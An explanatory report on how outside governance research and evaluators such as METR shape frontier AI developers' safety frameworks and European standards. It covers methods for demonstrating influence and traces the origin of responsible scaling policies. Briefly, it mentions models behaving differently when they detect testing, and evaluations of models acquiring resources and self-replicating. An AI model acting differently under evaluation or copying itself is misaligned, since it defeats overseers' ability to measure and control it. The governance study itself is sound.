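# How outside governance research influences frontier AI developers and standards bodies

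## What counts as outside research influencing a developer or a standards body?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They mostly decide for themselves how to handle severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Governance researchers study the rules, institutions and procedures that could steer those decisions. They work at universities, nonprofits such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, and think tanks such as RAND, and they usually have no authority over any company. Their work influences a developer when it changes the company's written policies or what it does with its models, and a standards body when it changes the wording of a technical standard.

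External evaluators test a developer's models or look for flaws in the developer's argument that a model is safe enough. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. METR also does governance research, so evaluation and governance research overlap. An evaluator has a less formal role than a financial auditor. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots without guaranteed access.

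Standards bodies write technical standards by committee. ISO and IEC do this internationally, and CEN and CENELEC do it for Europe. In the United States, NIST, a government agency, plays a similar role.

### Why anyone would listen

Companies have reasons to take outside advice even when they are free to ignore it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, gives the developers' own reasons in its technical report on third-party assessments. An outside assessment can build confidence in a safety claim, add a method independent of the company's, and supply expertise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds a more specific reason. The company wants to account for its decisions in public, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to let a few outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions.

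Governments and customers want reassurance too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the EU, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. AI companies also have a commercial motive. According to Reuters, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they pitch external evaluators as a guardrail that spares them from slowing down.

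Companies also need ideas when they have promised to publish a policy. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for severe risks, and four more joined later. Using a proposal that somebody else has already worked out probably saves a company a good deal of effort in writing such a policy.

Standards committees have their own reasons for accepting outside text. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2025), in their guide to standards under the EU's AI Act, explain that CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who draft European standards. Someone who has time and brings usable text is probably welcome. The drafters may reject a comment from a national standards body outright, but that country may then vote against the finished draft.

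### What there is to change

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the twelve that companies had published by that December, and OpenAI's has the usual parts. It starts from a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which stricter rules apply. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give them. An evaluation then measures whether the model has reached that level, and testers have to draw out everything the model can do or they will underestimate it. If the model reaches the threshold, the company must apply safeguards, such as limits on what users can get from the model and tighter security against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The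 framework also sets out what the company will do while those safeguards fall short. OpenAI says that it will not deploy a "High" model until it has sufficiently minimized the risk, and for the next level, "Critical", it requires safeguards even during development. Accountability provisions set out who checks that the company follows the framework, whether an internal group, the board or an outsider. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks, capability thresholds in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

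Technical standards are voluntary, so they gain force less directly. The AI Act states outcomes, such as requiring providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but leaves the method open. As Pouget and colleagues describe it, the European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write the method down. Experts draft the standard, national bodies comment and then vote, and the organisations publish the result. If the Commission judges that the text meets its request and fits the law, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities and courts then presume that a company which follows the standard complies with the matching part of the Act. A company may still use another method, but it then relies on its own reading of the law and gets no such presumption. A sentence that a volunteer proposed in a working group can therefore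 become the safest way to comply with a statute. Safety frameworks can also gain legal force, and more directly. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR excerpts, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

### The channels

Research reaches these texts, and the practices behind them, by at least eight routes.

- Published proposals: in June 2025 METR set out in public what it thought companies should disclose about the risks of frontier models.
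- Private consultation: METR gave OpenAI recommendations on its risk experiments with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and later published a summary of the advice and of OpenAI's follow-up.
- Joint authorship: the researcher Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and appears among the contributors to its system card (a report on a model's tests and limits) for GPT-4o, according to Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*.
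- Formal comments: the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit, commented on draft EU rules for evaluating general-purpose models and backed their provision for access to model weights.
- Seats on drafting committees: a national standards body can appoint an academic to the working group that drafts a European standard.
- Evaluation agreements: in October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems.
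- Public scoring of companies: METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which companies have published a framework and which have promised one without delivering.
- Jobs at developers: one member of a team that assessed Anthropic in 2026 was in talks with the company about a job, Bak-Coleman reports, and a researcher who makes that move takes her ideas along.

A proposal has to persuade somebody, but a public list can work through embarrassment alone. It is hard to tell from the list whether embarrassment had any effect. One version of METR's page listed NVIDIA among the companies without a framework, and NVIDIA had published one by December 2025. Embarrassment may have prompted this, or NVIDIA may have been working on a framework all along. Consultation and hiring may leave no public trace.

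Developers also influence outside research. A team drawn largely from universities and nonprofits wrote the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and had full discretion over its content, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts. A developer that later adopts an idea from such a report may be adopting a version that its own staff helped to adjust.

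### Four steps from a proposal to lower risk

Influence has four steps, and it can stop partway. First, someone with a say in the decision notices the proposal. Second, the proposal appears in a policy, contract or standard, which is adoption in text. Third, the organisation does what the text says, which is adoption in practice. Finally, the practice reduces risk.

Suppose a university researcher posts a paper arguing that developers should repeat their tests for cyberattack skills whenever they connect a model to new tools, because a model that can only chat may fail at a task it could finish with a web browser and a place to run code.

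The people who run testing at the developer may never read the proposal. Or the head of testing may read it, like it and bring it to a meeting, where the product team points out that each round of tests would delay a launch by a week. In that case, the company has noticed the proposal but has not changed its framework.

Suppose instead that she wins the argument, and the next version of the framework commits the company to testing again "after significant changes in tool access". Over the following year the company connects the model to four new tools, and each time a manager decides that the change was not significant. This is adoption only in text, but anyone who read just the framework would count it as a success.

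Even if the company does rerun the tests all four times, the risk may stay the same. The tests may be too easy to reveal anything, or the model may behave differently because it can tell it is being tested, which Bengio and colleagues say has become more common. An accurate warning also does no good if the safeguards it triggers are weak. The paper has made people safer only if the tests find a real danger that the company would otherwise have missed, and the company then acts on it effectively.

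The steps need not come in this order. A company can quietly start retesting and write the rule down a year later, or never. Standards involve an extra step, because the committee adopts the text but companies have to put it into practice. A working group may also drop a contested passage before the vote to get the draft through, even if every member had noticed the proposal behind it.

The texts are mostly public, but practice is much harder for outsiders to observe. Bengio and colleagues note that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist.

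### How far outside is "outside"?

The simplest test counts researchers as outside if they do not work for the developer whose practice is in question. The test is quick to apply, but it misses a lot because someone who isn't an employee can still depend on the company in other ways.

The most obvious way an outside evaluator can depend on developers is financially. METR does not accept funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does use a significant amount of free access to the companies' models for its evaluations, research and engineering. Its founder, Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR also has to compete with the developers for staff. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that the developers pay into a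 common fund. Investment can also tie an evaluator to a company's rival. OpenAI announced Goodfire as an assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in the firm in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

An evaluator that takes no money from developers still depends on them for access, and rules about funding don't address that dependence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models, and each company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships affected the design of the exercise and how hard it pushed back on redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that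 had little bearing on its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions.

Contracts determine what an evaluator may say. Under arrangements Reuters described in October 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish its review. METR does not, although Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Both organisations are outside Anthropic, but METR is considerably more independent. Evaluators with access must also keep some information confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which cover its relationships with developers as well as their secrets.

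Evaluators can have ties to developers through job moves and friendships. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then received a credit on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman uses this case to criticize AEF-1, a set of independence conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. The AEF-1 checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time, but not their previous or later jobs. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Social ties are harder still to write into a checklist. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

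"Outside" has a different meaning on a standards committee. The people who draft a European standard are volunteers employed elsewhere, some of them possibly by companies that will have to follow it. An academic in the working group is therefore outside the industry but inside the committee. European rules ask all the experts to work for the benefit of the European community, even against the wishes of whoever pays their salary and travel, but the minutes would not show how far a given expert does so.

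## How can such influence be shown?

The university researcher in the earlier example wants developers to retest a model whenever they connect it to new tools. Suppose she posts her paper in March, and in September a developer adds a rule to its safety framework on retesting after changes in tool access. The paper may have led to the rule, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. The company's own engineers may have noticed in February that a web browser gave the model new skills, and drawn the same conclusion. A large customer may have asked for the rule, or a competitor may have introduced one over the summer.

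People who work with the same models tend to notice the same problems, so an idea for managing them can easily arise in several places at once. Laws and company policies may also push people in the same direction as research. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Many in the United States and Britain first came to care about responsible AI through company policy or public debate, while Europeans often cited EU rules such as the GDPR, the data-protection law. The studies deal more with fairness, privacy and explainability than with severe risks, but a safety framework probably has just as many possible causes.

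Researchers and company staff also talk before either side publishes anything. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's published safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. They thank a company employee for clarifying its main claim before they began the project. This exchange was small and disclosed, but in a longer one, a company's own idea could come back to it as outside advice. Anyone who compared only the publication dates would then get the direction of influence backwards.

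When a company credits outside research for a policy, the researcher can show the credit to a funder or hiring committee, and the company can present the policy as the product of independent expertise. A generous acknowledgement takes almost no effort, and if the company would have adopted the policy anyway, neither side has much reason to say so.

### What each kind of record can show

Publication dates can rule out a paper as the cause of a company's rule. A paper published in March could not have caused a rule published in February, unless the researcher had sent someone at the company an earlier draft. The test depends on when the idea first reached the company and when the company decided on the rule, and outsiders seldom know either date.

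Shared wording is easy to find but also easy to overrate as evidence of influence, because everyone in a small field uses the same phrases. Unusual shared details are stronger evidence. Wang (2026) proposes treating detailed features of an outcome as what one would expect to see if a particular cause had produced it. For example, if a paper called for retesting a model after adding any tool that lets it run code for longer than 40 minutes, and a framework used the same 40 minutes, coincidence would be hard to believe, though both might have taken the number from another source.

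A company can also keep a proposal's vocabulary but adopt rather little of it, for example by changing "must" to "may". *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins and Saeri, 2025) examines what the framework permits and requires as well as what it claims. It concludes that the framework encourages the deployment of systems with "Medium" capabilities and lets the chief executive deploy more dangerous ones.

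A citation in a company's policy proves that someone there knew of the paper by the time the policy came out, but not why they cited it. In *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) traced research papers into patents and tried to sort the citations by motive, searching for words such as "extension" and "use". They gave up because the results were poor. Acknowledgements are no easier to interpret, because a company may thank someone who changed the policy after a long argument or someone who only skimmed a draft.

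Other researchers also describe outside groups' influence. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) credits METR with "a crucial role in popularizing" the concept of safety frameworks. This is informed testimony, but a group can popularize an idea it didn't originate, and the remark doesn't show what any particular company would have done without METR.

Some companies attach a change log, a list of revisions, to each new version of a policy. The log narrows down when a rule was added, and it may draw attention to a commitment the company has softened. If the log also gives a reason for a change, the reason may be too vague to test, such as "feedback from external experts", which doesn't identify the experts.

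Recommendations that a researcher publishes together with the developer's reply are better evidence, as with METR's advice on gpt-oss. Readers can see what the researcher recommended, what the developer accepted and what it rejected. They still can't see what the developer had already planned. A researcher who hears about those plans may, in good faith, recommend something the developer was about to do anyway.

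The most exact record of influence may be the comment-resolution table that standards committees keep. When a draft goes out for comment, each national body enters the clause it objects to, its reason and the replacement text it wants, and the committee adds its decision. If a researcher's sentence appears as a proposed change, is marked "accepted" and then appears in the next draft, there is hardly any doubt about how it got there. But the table usually identifies the country and not the person who wrote the comment, and several countries may ask for the same change. A compromise that two delegates worked out informally may show up only as "accepted with modifications". Outsiders also often can't see the tables.

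Interviews can reveal motives that documents leave out. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) followed North Carolina before, during and after the release of its AI plan. The state's documents recorded what officials had decided but rarely the limits they had worked under, so the researchers relied on interviews to learn about those limits. Watching people at work is better still, because an observer hears the reasons they give at the time, before anyone knows which version of events will look good. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) describes 12 months of observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through an AI audit. The researchers sat in on internal meetings and meetings with the auditors.

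Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only three reported contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people as they work. Interviewees forget things and protect their employers. In one of the reviewed studies, Vaast returned in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners who had given interviews in 2020, which reduces the reliance on memory.

Researchers who work at the company they study can see more than outsiders, but they need safeguards. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) studied a company whose AI governance officer was also the paper's first author. An outside researcher therefore helped run the study's workshop and observed it independently, and the company could check the manuscript only for commercially sensitive information. A study of influence inside a frontier developer would need similar safeguards.

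Researchers' own claims of impact are sometimes the only source for a private meeting. A claim that names the meeting, the draft and the sentence that changed gives others something to check, but a claim that the work "informed" a policy does not. *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) explains that praise from someone with a stake in a project is weak evidence because they would probably praise it whether or not it had worked. Mayne has also argued that stakeholders' opinions about a contribution are not central to establishing it. By the same reasoning, a researcher's admission that she had little influence is stronger evidence than a claim that she had a lot, so if she says that the company had already drafted the rule when she first called, she is probably right.

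### Process tracing

Political scientists who study a single event can't rerun history with one thing changed, so many of them use process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines this as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. The investigator works out what should have happened at each step if an explanation is true, then looks for evidence that it did.

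A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain plausible. If nobody with a say in the framework had come across the retesting proposal, even second-hand, by the time the company decided, then the paper did not cause the rule. Passing the test only slightly strengthens the explanation, since people read many papers that don't affect their decisions.

Smoking-gun evidence is evidence that would be very surprising if the paper had not influenced the company. One example is an email in which the head of testing pastes a paragraph from the paper and writes "we should do this". Not finding such an email weakens the claim of influence only somewhat, and hardly at all if outsiders cannot read the company's email.

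Collier's other two categories are straw-in-the-wind evidence and doubly decisive tests. Straw-in-the-wind evidence slightly favours one explanation but fits the alternatives nearly as well, and most similar wording is evidence of this kind. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Minutes might provide one if they recorded that the company rejected retesting in June, then accepted it in July after a staff member presented the paper, and that it had considered nothing else new. BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, notes that evaluators rarely have evidence like that. Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly, because the same clue can be strong or weak depending on what the investigator already knows.

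An investigator has to test rival explanations equally hard. Befani and Mayne imagine a programme that trains teachers to give girls more support, after which the girls' test scores rise. The training may have worked, or a garment factory may have closed, leaving girls who used to work there with time to study. If no factory closed, the second explanation fails its hoop test. For the retesting rule, an investigator would check whether the engineers had seen the model gain skills from a browser, and whether the customer had asked for anything.

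Both rival explanations may be true, and the paper may have mattered as well. For example, engineers who had already seen the problem might still have needed the paper to persuade the product team. Collier, in a note he added in 2019, cites later work on rival explanations that can be true together.

### Contribution analysis

Contribution analysis, a method developed to evaluate public programmes, assumes that a programme is unlikely to be the sole cause of a change. Befani and Mayne describe a "causal package", a set of causes that together were enough, or probably enough, to produce the result. The investigator asks whether the programme was an essential part of that package.

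The retesting paper could not change a framework alone. But suppose the company had just given its model a web browser, the head of testing was worried about it, and the framework was due for revision. Together with the paper, these circumstances might have been enough to produce the new rule. If they would not have been enough without the paper, the paper was a cause of the rule, even though something else, such as an order from a regulator, could have led to the same text. Philosophers call such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

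To make the case, the investigator writes down a theory of change, which lists each link between the research and the outcome and the assumptions behind it. Here, the links might be that the researcher briefed the testing team, the team proposed the rule, and senior managers accepted it for reasons the team had taken from the paper. Befani and Mayne give four conditions for inferring a cause: the theory is plausible, the planned activities took place, evidence supports each link and its assumptions, and the investigator has accounted for other influences. A weak link shows where more evidence is needed. The result is usually an argument that the research most likely made a difference, rather than proof that it did.

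Research can contribute to a decision without having counterfactual influence, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. For example, a second researcher might have sent the testing team the same proposal, which was still unread when the company adopted the rule. Without the first paper, the team would have opened the second a week later and written the same rule. The first paper contributed to the rule but made hardly any difference. Philosophers call this late pre-emption. *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference* concludes from puzzles about causation that philosophers have been using two concepts, which they need to keep separate. Palenberg (2023), in *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis*, recounts how Mayne's thinking changed on whether the method could and should answer counterfactual questions.

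Showing that a researcher influenced a company's rule takes evidence of what the company would have done without her advice. If several developers that had never heard of her wrote the same rule within the same few months, it was probably coming anyway. If only the company she advised did so, her claim is stronger, although companies that seek advice may also be the most inclined to act. Even if some rule was inevitable, her advice had counterfactual influence if it made the rule earlier or stricter, for example by bringing it forward a year or replacing a vague promise with a number.

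### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, and it expresses the strength of that evidence as a number. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose an investigator starts with a probability of 0.40 that the March paper had counterfactual influence on the September rule. She then finds that the company's announcement credits the researcher by name. She puts the chance of such a credit at 0.6 if the influence was real and 0.2 if it was not. The credit is therefore three times as likely if the influence was real, and this figure of three is its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule gives:

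P(influence | credit) = (0.40 × 0.6) / (0.40 × 0.6 + 0.60 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.36 ≈ 0.67

Of 100 such cases, 40 would involve real influence, and 24 of those would come with a credit. The other 60 would involve no influence, but 12 of those would also come with a credit. So 24 of the 36 credits, or two thirds, would go with real influence.

If she had found only similar wording, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, she would have learned much less. The odds would have risen from 40:60 to 48:60, and the probability from 0.40 to 0.44.

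Much depends on the 0.2, the probability of a credit without counterfactual influence. The cases without such influence include some in which the company never used the paper and others in which staff used it but would have written the rule anyway. A credit is quite likely in the second kind of case. If the probability should be 0.4 instead of 0.2, a credit raises the investigator's estimate only from 0.40 to 0.50. Credits from a company that thanks everybody are weaker evidence for the same reason. A missing credit is also evidence, because on the original figures its probability is 0.4 with influence and 0.8 without it. Finding no credit would lower the estimate from 0.40 to 0.25.

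If she found both clues, she can multiply the two ratios to get 3.6, which gives a final probability of 0.71, but only if the clues are independent. If the same employee copied the wording and wrote the thank-you, the second clue adds little to the first. Likewise, ten articles that repeat one researcher's account count as one piece of evidence.

The result is only as reliable as the guesses that go into it. The main benefit is that the investigator has to ask how likely she would have been to see the same evidence if she were wrong. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* presents a method of this kind, contribution tracing, which has explicit criteria for collecting data and measuring confidence. It lists less confirmation bias among the method's advantages.

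### Missing evidence

Confidential drafts can make it hard to tell who influenced a company's framework. A company might show a draft to a dozen outsiders who have all promised not to discuss it. Any of them may have changed the text, but the public will hear only about the researcher who published a paper. Confidentiality can also keep the public from seeing an early company draft that would prove the company had the idea before the researcher did.

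Failed proposals are hard to find, because few companies announce the ideas they ignored. If fifty researchers publish ten recommendations each, a few of the five hundred will match some later framework by luck, and people will remember those few. An investigator who searches backwards from an adopted rule will nearly always find an earlier proposal like it, but will miss those that failed (survivorship bias). A safer method is to start with a dated list of proposals and follow each one forward, including those that were never adopted.

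Impact reports for funders make the problem worse. A nonprofit that wants its grant renewed will describe its best cases and has little reason to mention meetings that led to nothing, so its report can overstate its influence even if every sentence is accurate.

No study appears to have measured directly how much governance research changes what frontier developers write or do. The closest quantitative work is probably by Septiandri and colleagues, who identified 1,747 papers on responsible AI from 2015 to 2022 and looked for citations to them in US patents. The share cited in at least one patent ranged from 2.8% for papers on accountability to 7.8% for papers on sustainability, and citations typically took more than eight years to appear. Between 41% and 56% of the papers, depending on the topic, had gone into code repositories, usually much sooner. The team did not measure uptake in policy,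 though it suggested comparing the topics of papers with the drafting of laws such as the EU's AI Act. Patent citations are also a poor guide to research's influence on safety frameworks, since a company can rewrite a framework in a few months.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws on 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five AI companies and six American universities, which shows who produces research but not who acts on it. Deng and colleagues report that companies increasingly adopt toolkits and guidelines for responsible AI, but they rely heavily on interviews with practitioners and don't trace particular rules to particular papers.

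For now, anyone who wants to credit research with a change at a developer or a standards body has to argue it case by case, and should be able to answer these questions:

- Did someone with a say in the decision know of the proposal before the company or committee decided?
- Who passed it on, and in which meeting, message, draft or formal comment?
- Does the adopted text share a detail with the proposal that common vocabulary or a common source would not explain?
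- Who is giving the credit, and would they have given it anyway?
- What other causes were at work, and has anyone tested them just as hard?
- Would much the same rule have appeared at about the same time without the research?
- What else did the same researchers propose, and what became of it?
- Does the organisation do what the adopted text requires?

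## Did outside researchers originate responsible scaling policies?

Outside researchers only partly originated responsible scaling policies (RSPs). Under an RSP, a developer stops further work on its models if they become too dangerous for the protections in place, and resumes when those protections improve. METR worked out much of the general design, and Anthropic, which published the first RSP, credits METR for this. But Anthropic had announced a plan for commitments of this kind six months before publishing its policy, and by then researchers inside and outside the companies were already working on the problem together.

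Until December 2023, METR was called ARC Evals and was a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano. The 2023 documents use the old name.

### The order of events

The public record starts in February 2023, with an online discussion about testing models for extreme risks and a one-day workshop on dangerous capabilities. Jade Leung, who worked at OpenAI, co-organised the workshop.

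On 8 March 2023, Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that it would soon commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an independent outside organisation evaluate its models. This plan contained the central idea of an RSP, although Anthropic hadn't yet named a threshold or a standard.

In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Shevlane, Farquhar and 19 colleagues, described in much more detail how testing could guide a company's decisions. It listed nine dangerous capabilities to test for, including cyberattack, deception and acquiring weapons, and proposed testing whether a model tends to use such abilities harmfully. It recommended that developers delay a training run, or pause one already under way, if the results were bad enough. It also recommended testing a model again before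 giving it more tools, which is close to what the imaginary researcher in the retesting example wanted.

Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The other eight came from universities and nonprofits, including two from the Centre for the Governance of AI and Christiano from ARC. The paper is hard to class as outside research because most of its authors worked for the companies it advised.

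The paper came close to being an RSP. It recommended that developers write internal policies for running the tests, reporting the results and responding to them. But it did not specify which protections each level of ability would require, and no company made any commitments in it.

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and METR published its own proposal on 26 September. OpenAI followed on 18 December, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024. The companies made their promises at the AI Seoul Summit four days later.

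### What METR proposed

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* sets out five components of a good policy. One of its examples, offered as an illustration and a best guess, is a future model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

- Limits: the developer says what it would have to observe to conclude that further scaling may be unsafe. Here the limit might be a model that can guide a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail.
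- Protections: the developer says what it would need in order to handle such a model safely. No user, inside or outside the company, should be able to get help with a bioweapon, and security should be strong enough that nobody malicious can steal the weights.
- Evaluation: the developer tests its models in a way that catches early warning signs, before a model reaches the limit.
- Response: the developer says what it will do if a model passes the limit and the protections aren't ready. If it cannot prevent misuse, it does not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot prevent theft, it secures the weights as well as it can and develops no more models with that ability until its security is good enough.
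- Accountability: the developer arranges for others to check that it keeps its commitments, lets third parties criticise the policy, and does not change it hastily or in secret.

METR hoped this structure would appeal both to people who expect a catastrophe, because developers promise to stop if a test finds a danger, and to people who think the worry is premature, because developers can continue until then. METR acknowledged that the compromise works only if the tests are accurate. It also described the policies as practice for later regulation, and in October 2023 it edited the page to clarify that it did not mean them as a substitute.

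METR thought it realistic that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI published its framework in less than three months, though it is debatable whether the framework was reasonably strong. A commentary from the time, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, called it clearly underspecified, noting that all the evaluations were only illustrative.

### The first three company frameworks

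In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the American safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its model Claude 2 at ASL-2 and wrote detailed rules for the next level, ASL-3. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) has four grades of risk, from "low" to "critical", in each of four categories. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced "Critical Capability Levels", each the minimum ability a model would need to contribute to severe harm. A summary titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* counts seven of these levels and gives the intervals between tests.

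Two of the companies measure those intervals in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken if methods had not improved. It rises when a company finds a better method or buys more chips.

| METR's component | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | ASL-3: the model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or succeeds at half of a set of self-replication tasks | Four grades each for cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy | Seven critical levels across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research |
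| Protections | Security that most non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat; before release, expert attackers must fail to get catastrophic help from the model | Safeguards that lower a model's risk grade; security to match its grade without them | Graded security and deployment measures for each critical level |
| Evaluation | After every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Tests on versions with and without safeguards, including versions tuned for misuse | After every sixfold rise in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning |
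| Response | Pause training if the security for the next level isn't ready | Deploy only at "medium" or below, and develop further only at "high" or below, after safeguards | Apply a plan that weighs benefits as well as risks |
| Accountability | Board approves changes; a responsible officer reports to it each quarter | A Safety Advisory Group advises leadership and the board | Periodic review; a Frontier Safety Team refines the framework |

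All three have a counterpart to each of METR's components, but some rows match less closely than others. Anthropic's response rule is the closest to METR's and included a commitment to pause, which a 2026 rewrite changed. Google DeepMind's announcement gives the company more discretion.

The frameworks also differ in how safeguards affect a model's rating. Anthropic asked what the model could do if someone stole it and spent up to 1% of its training cost on bringing out its abilities. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests didn't lower its level, because a thief could probably undo that training for less. OpenAI based release on the risk that remained after safeguards, so it could sell a model rated "high" in biology if safeguards brought the rating down to "medium".

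METR's five headings leave open details such as how often to test, and much depends on them. Anthropic aimed to set its tests to give a warning at no more than one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected a model to become dangerous, and it tested after every fourfold increase. A model that just missed the warning level at one unit of effective compute might become dangerous at six units, but Anthropic would test it again at four and should catch it. Google DeepMind also wanted at least a sixfold buffer, but it tested only after every sixfold increase. With the smallest buffer, the next test would come just as the model reached the dangerous level.

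### Three accounts of the origin

By date alone, Anthropic came first, since it described the idea in March and published the first policy a week before METR's page appeared. But the two organisations had talked beforehand. Anthropic says in its policy that its commitments follow the spirit of the RSP framework "being developed by" Christiano and METR, so METR's proposal existed in some form before 19 September. METR also says on its page that it had been consulting several parties about RSPs. In a footnote, it cites a press release from a California state senator, a speech by the British technology minister Michelle Donelan, and Anthropic's announcement. METR does not say what any of them suggested.

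The best evidence that outside researchers originated the policy is the credit Anthropic gave them. In its announcement, Anthropic recognised METR's leadership in "originating and spearheading" the wider framework and said that this had inspired its own approach. Anthropic could plausibly have claimed that credit for itself. It also said that METR's advice had mattered most in the tests for autonomous abilities.

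METR studied whether a model could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles, and tested GPT-4 and Claude for this before their wider release. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include a version of that danger. Anthropic set its threshold at half of the tasks on a list that it developed in consultation with Christiano and METR. OpenAI's framework covers a model that can "profitably survive and replicate" with very little instruction, and Google DeepMind's covers one that can pay for extra copies of itself on rented hardware. The three companies are unlikely to have settled independently on a danger in which a small nonprofit specialised, although they could also have learned about it from one another. In its December 2025 comparison, METR no longer listed self-replication among the main threats in Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy, and listed automated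 AI research instead.

METR's and Anthropic's texts also contain a similar, unusual exception. METR suggested that a developer might continue its work despite the danger if other developers' recklessness posed an even greater risk and it had tried everything else. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were about to cause a global catastrophe, after consulting governments and making its case to the public where possible. Anthropic's exception is narrower, but two organisations that had never discussed the idea would be unlikely to publish such similar exceptions a week apart. The similarity doesn't show which of them thought of it first.

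The main evidence that developers invented RSPs is Anthropic's March statement, which announced the basic idea six months before METR published anything on RSPs. METR may have suggested the idea privately, since the two organisations were in contact about testing Claude around that time. Or Anthropic may have thought of it alone and turned to METR for the details. Emails or drafts from before 8 March 2023 could settle the question, but none are public.

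The developers did much of the design. Anthropic devised the safety levels, and OpenAI devised the grades before and after safeguards. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues) calls Anthropic's policy "the original example" of an RSP, and it was the first to be published. METR says that it introduced the concept in 2023. These claims can both be true, because METR is claiming the idea rather than the finished policy. Anthropic also credits METR, which is stronger evidence than METR's claim about itself.

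A shared network best explains the record. Christiano wrote the May paper with Leung of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and ten people from Google DeepMind. They thank METR's founder, Beth Barnes, for comments. One coauthor, Allan Dafoe, announced Google DeepMind's framework a year later with two colleagues. METR credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design of RSPs, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language, but it also acknowledges the many people who had worked on similar ideas.

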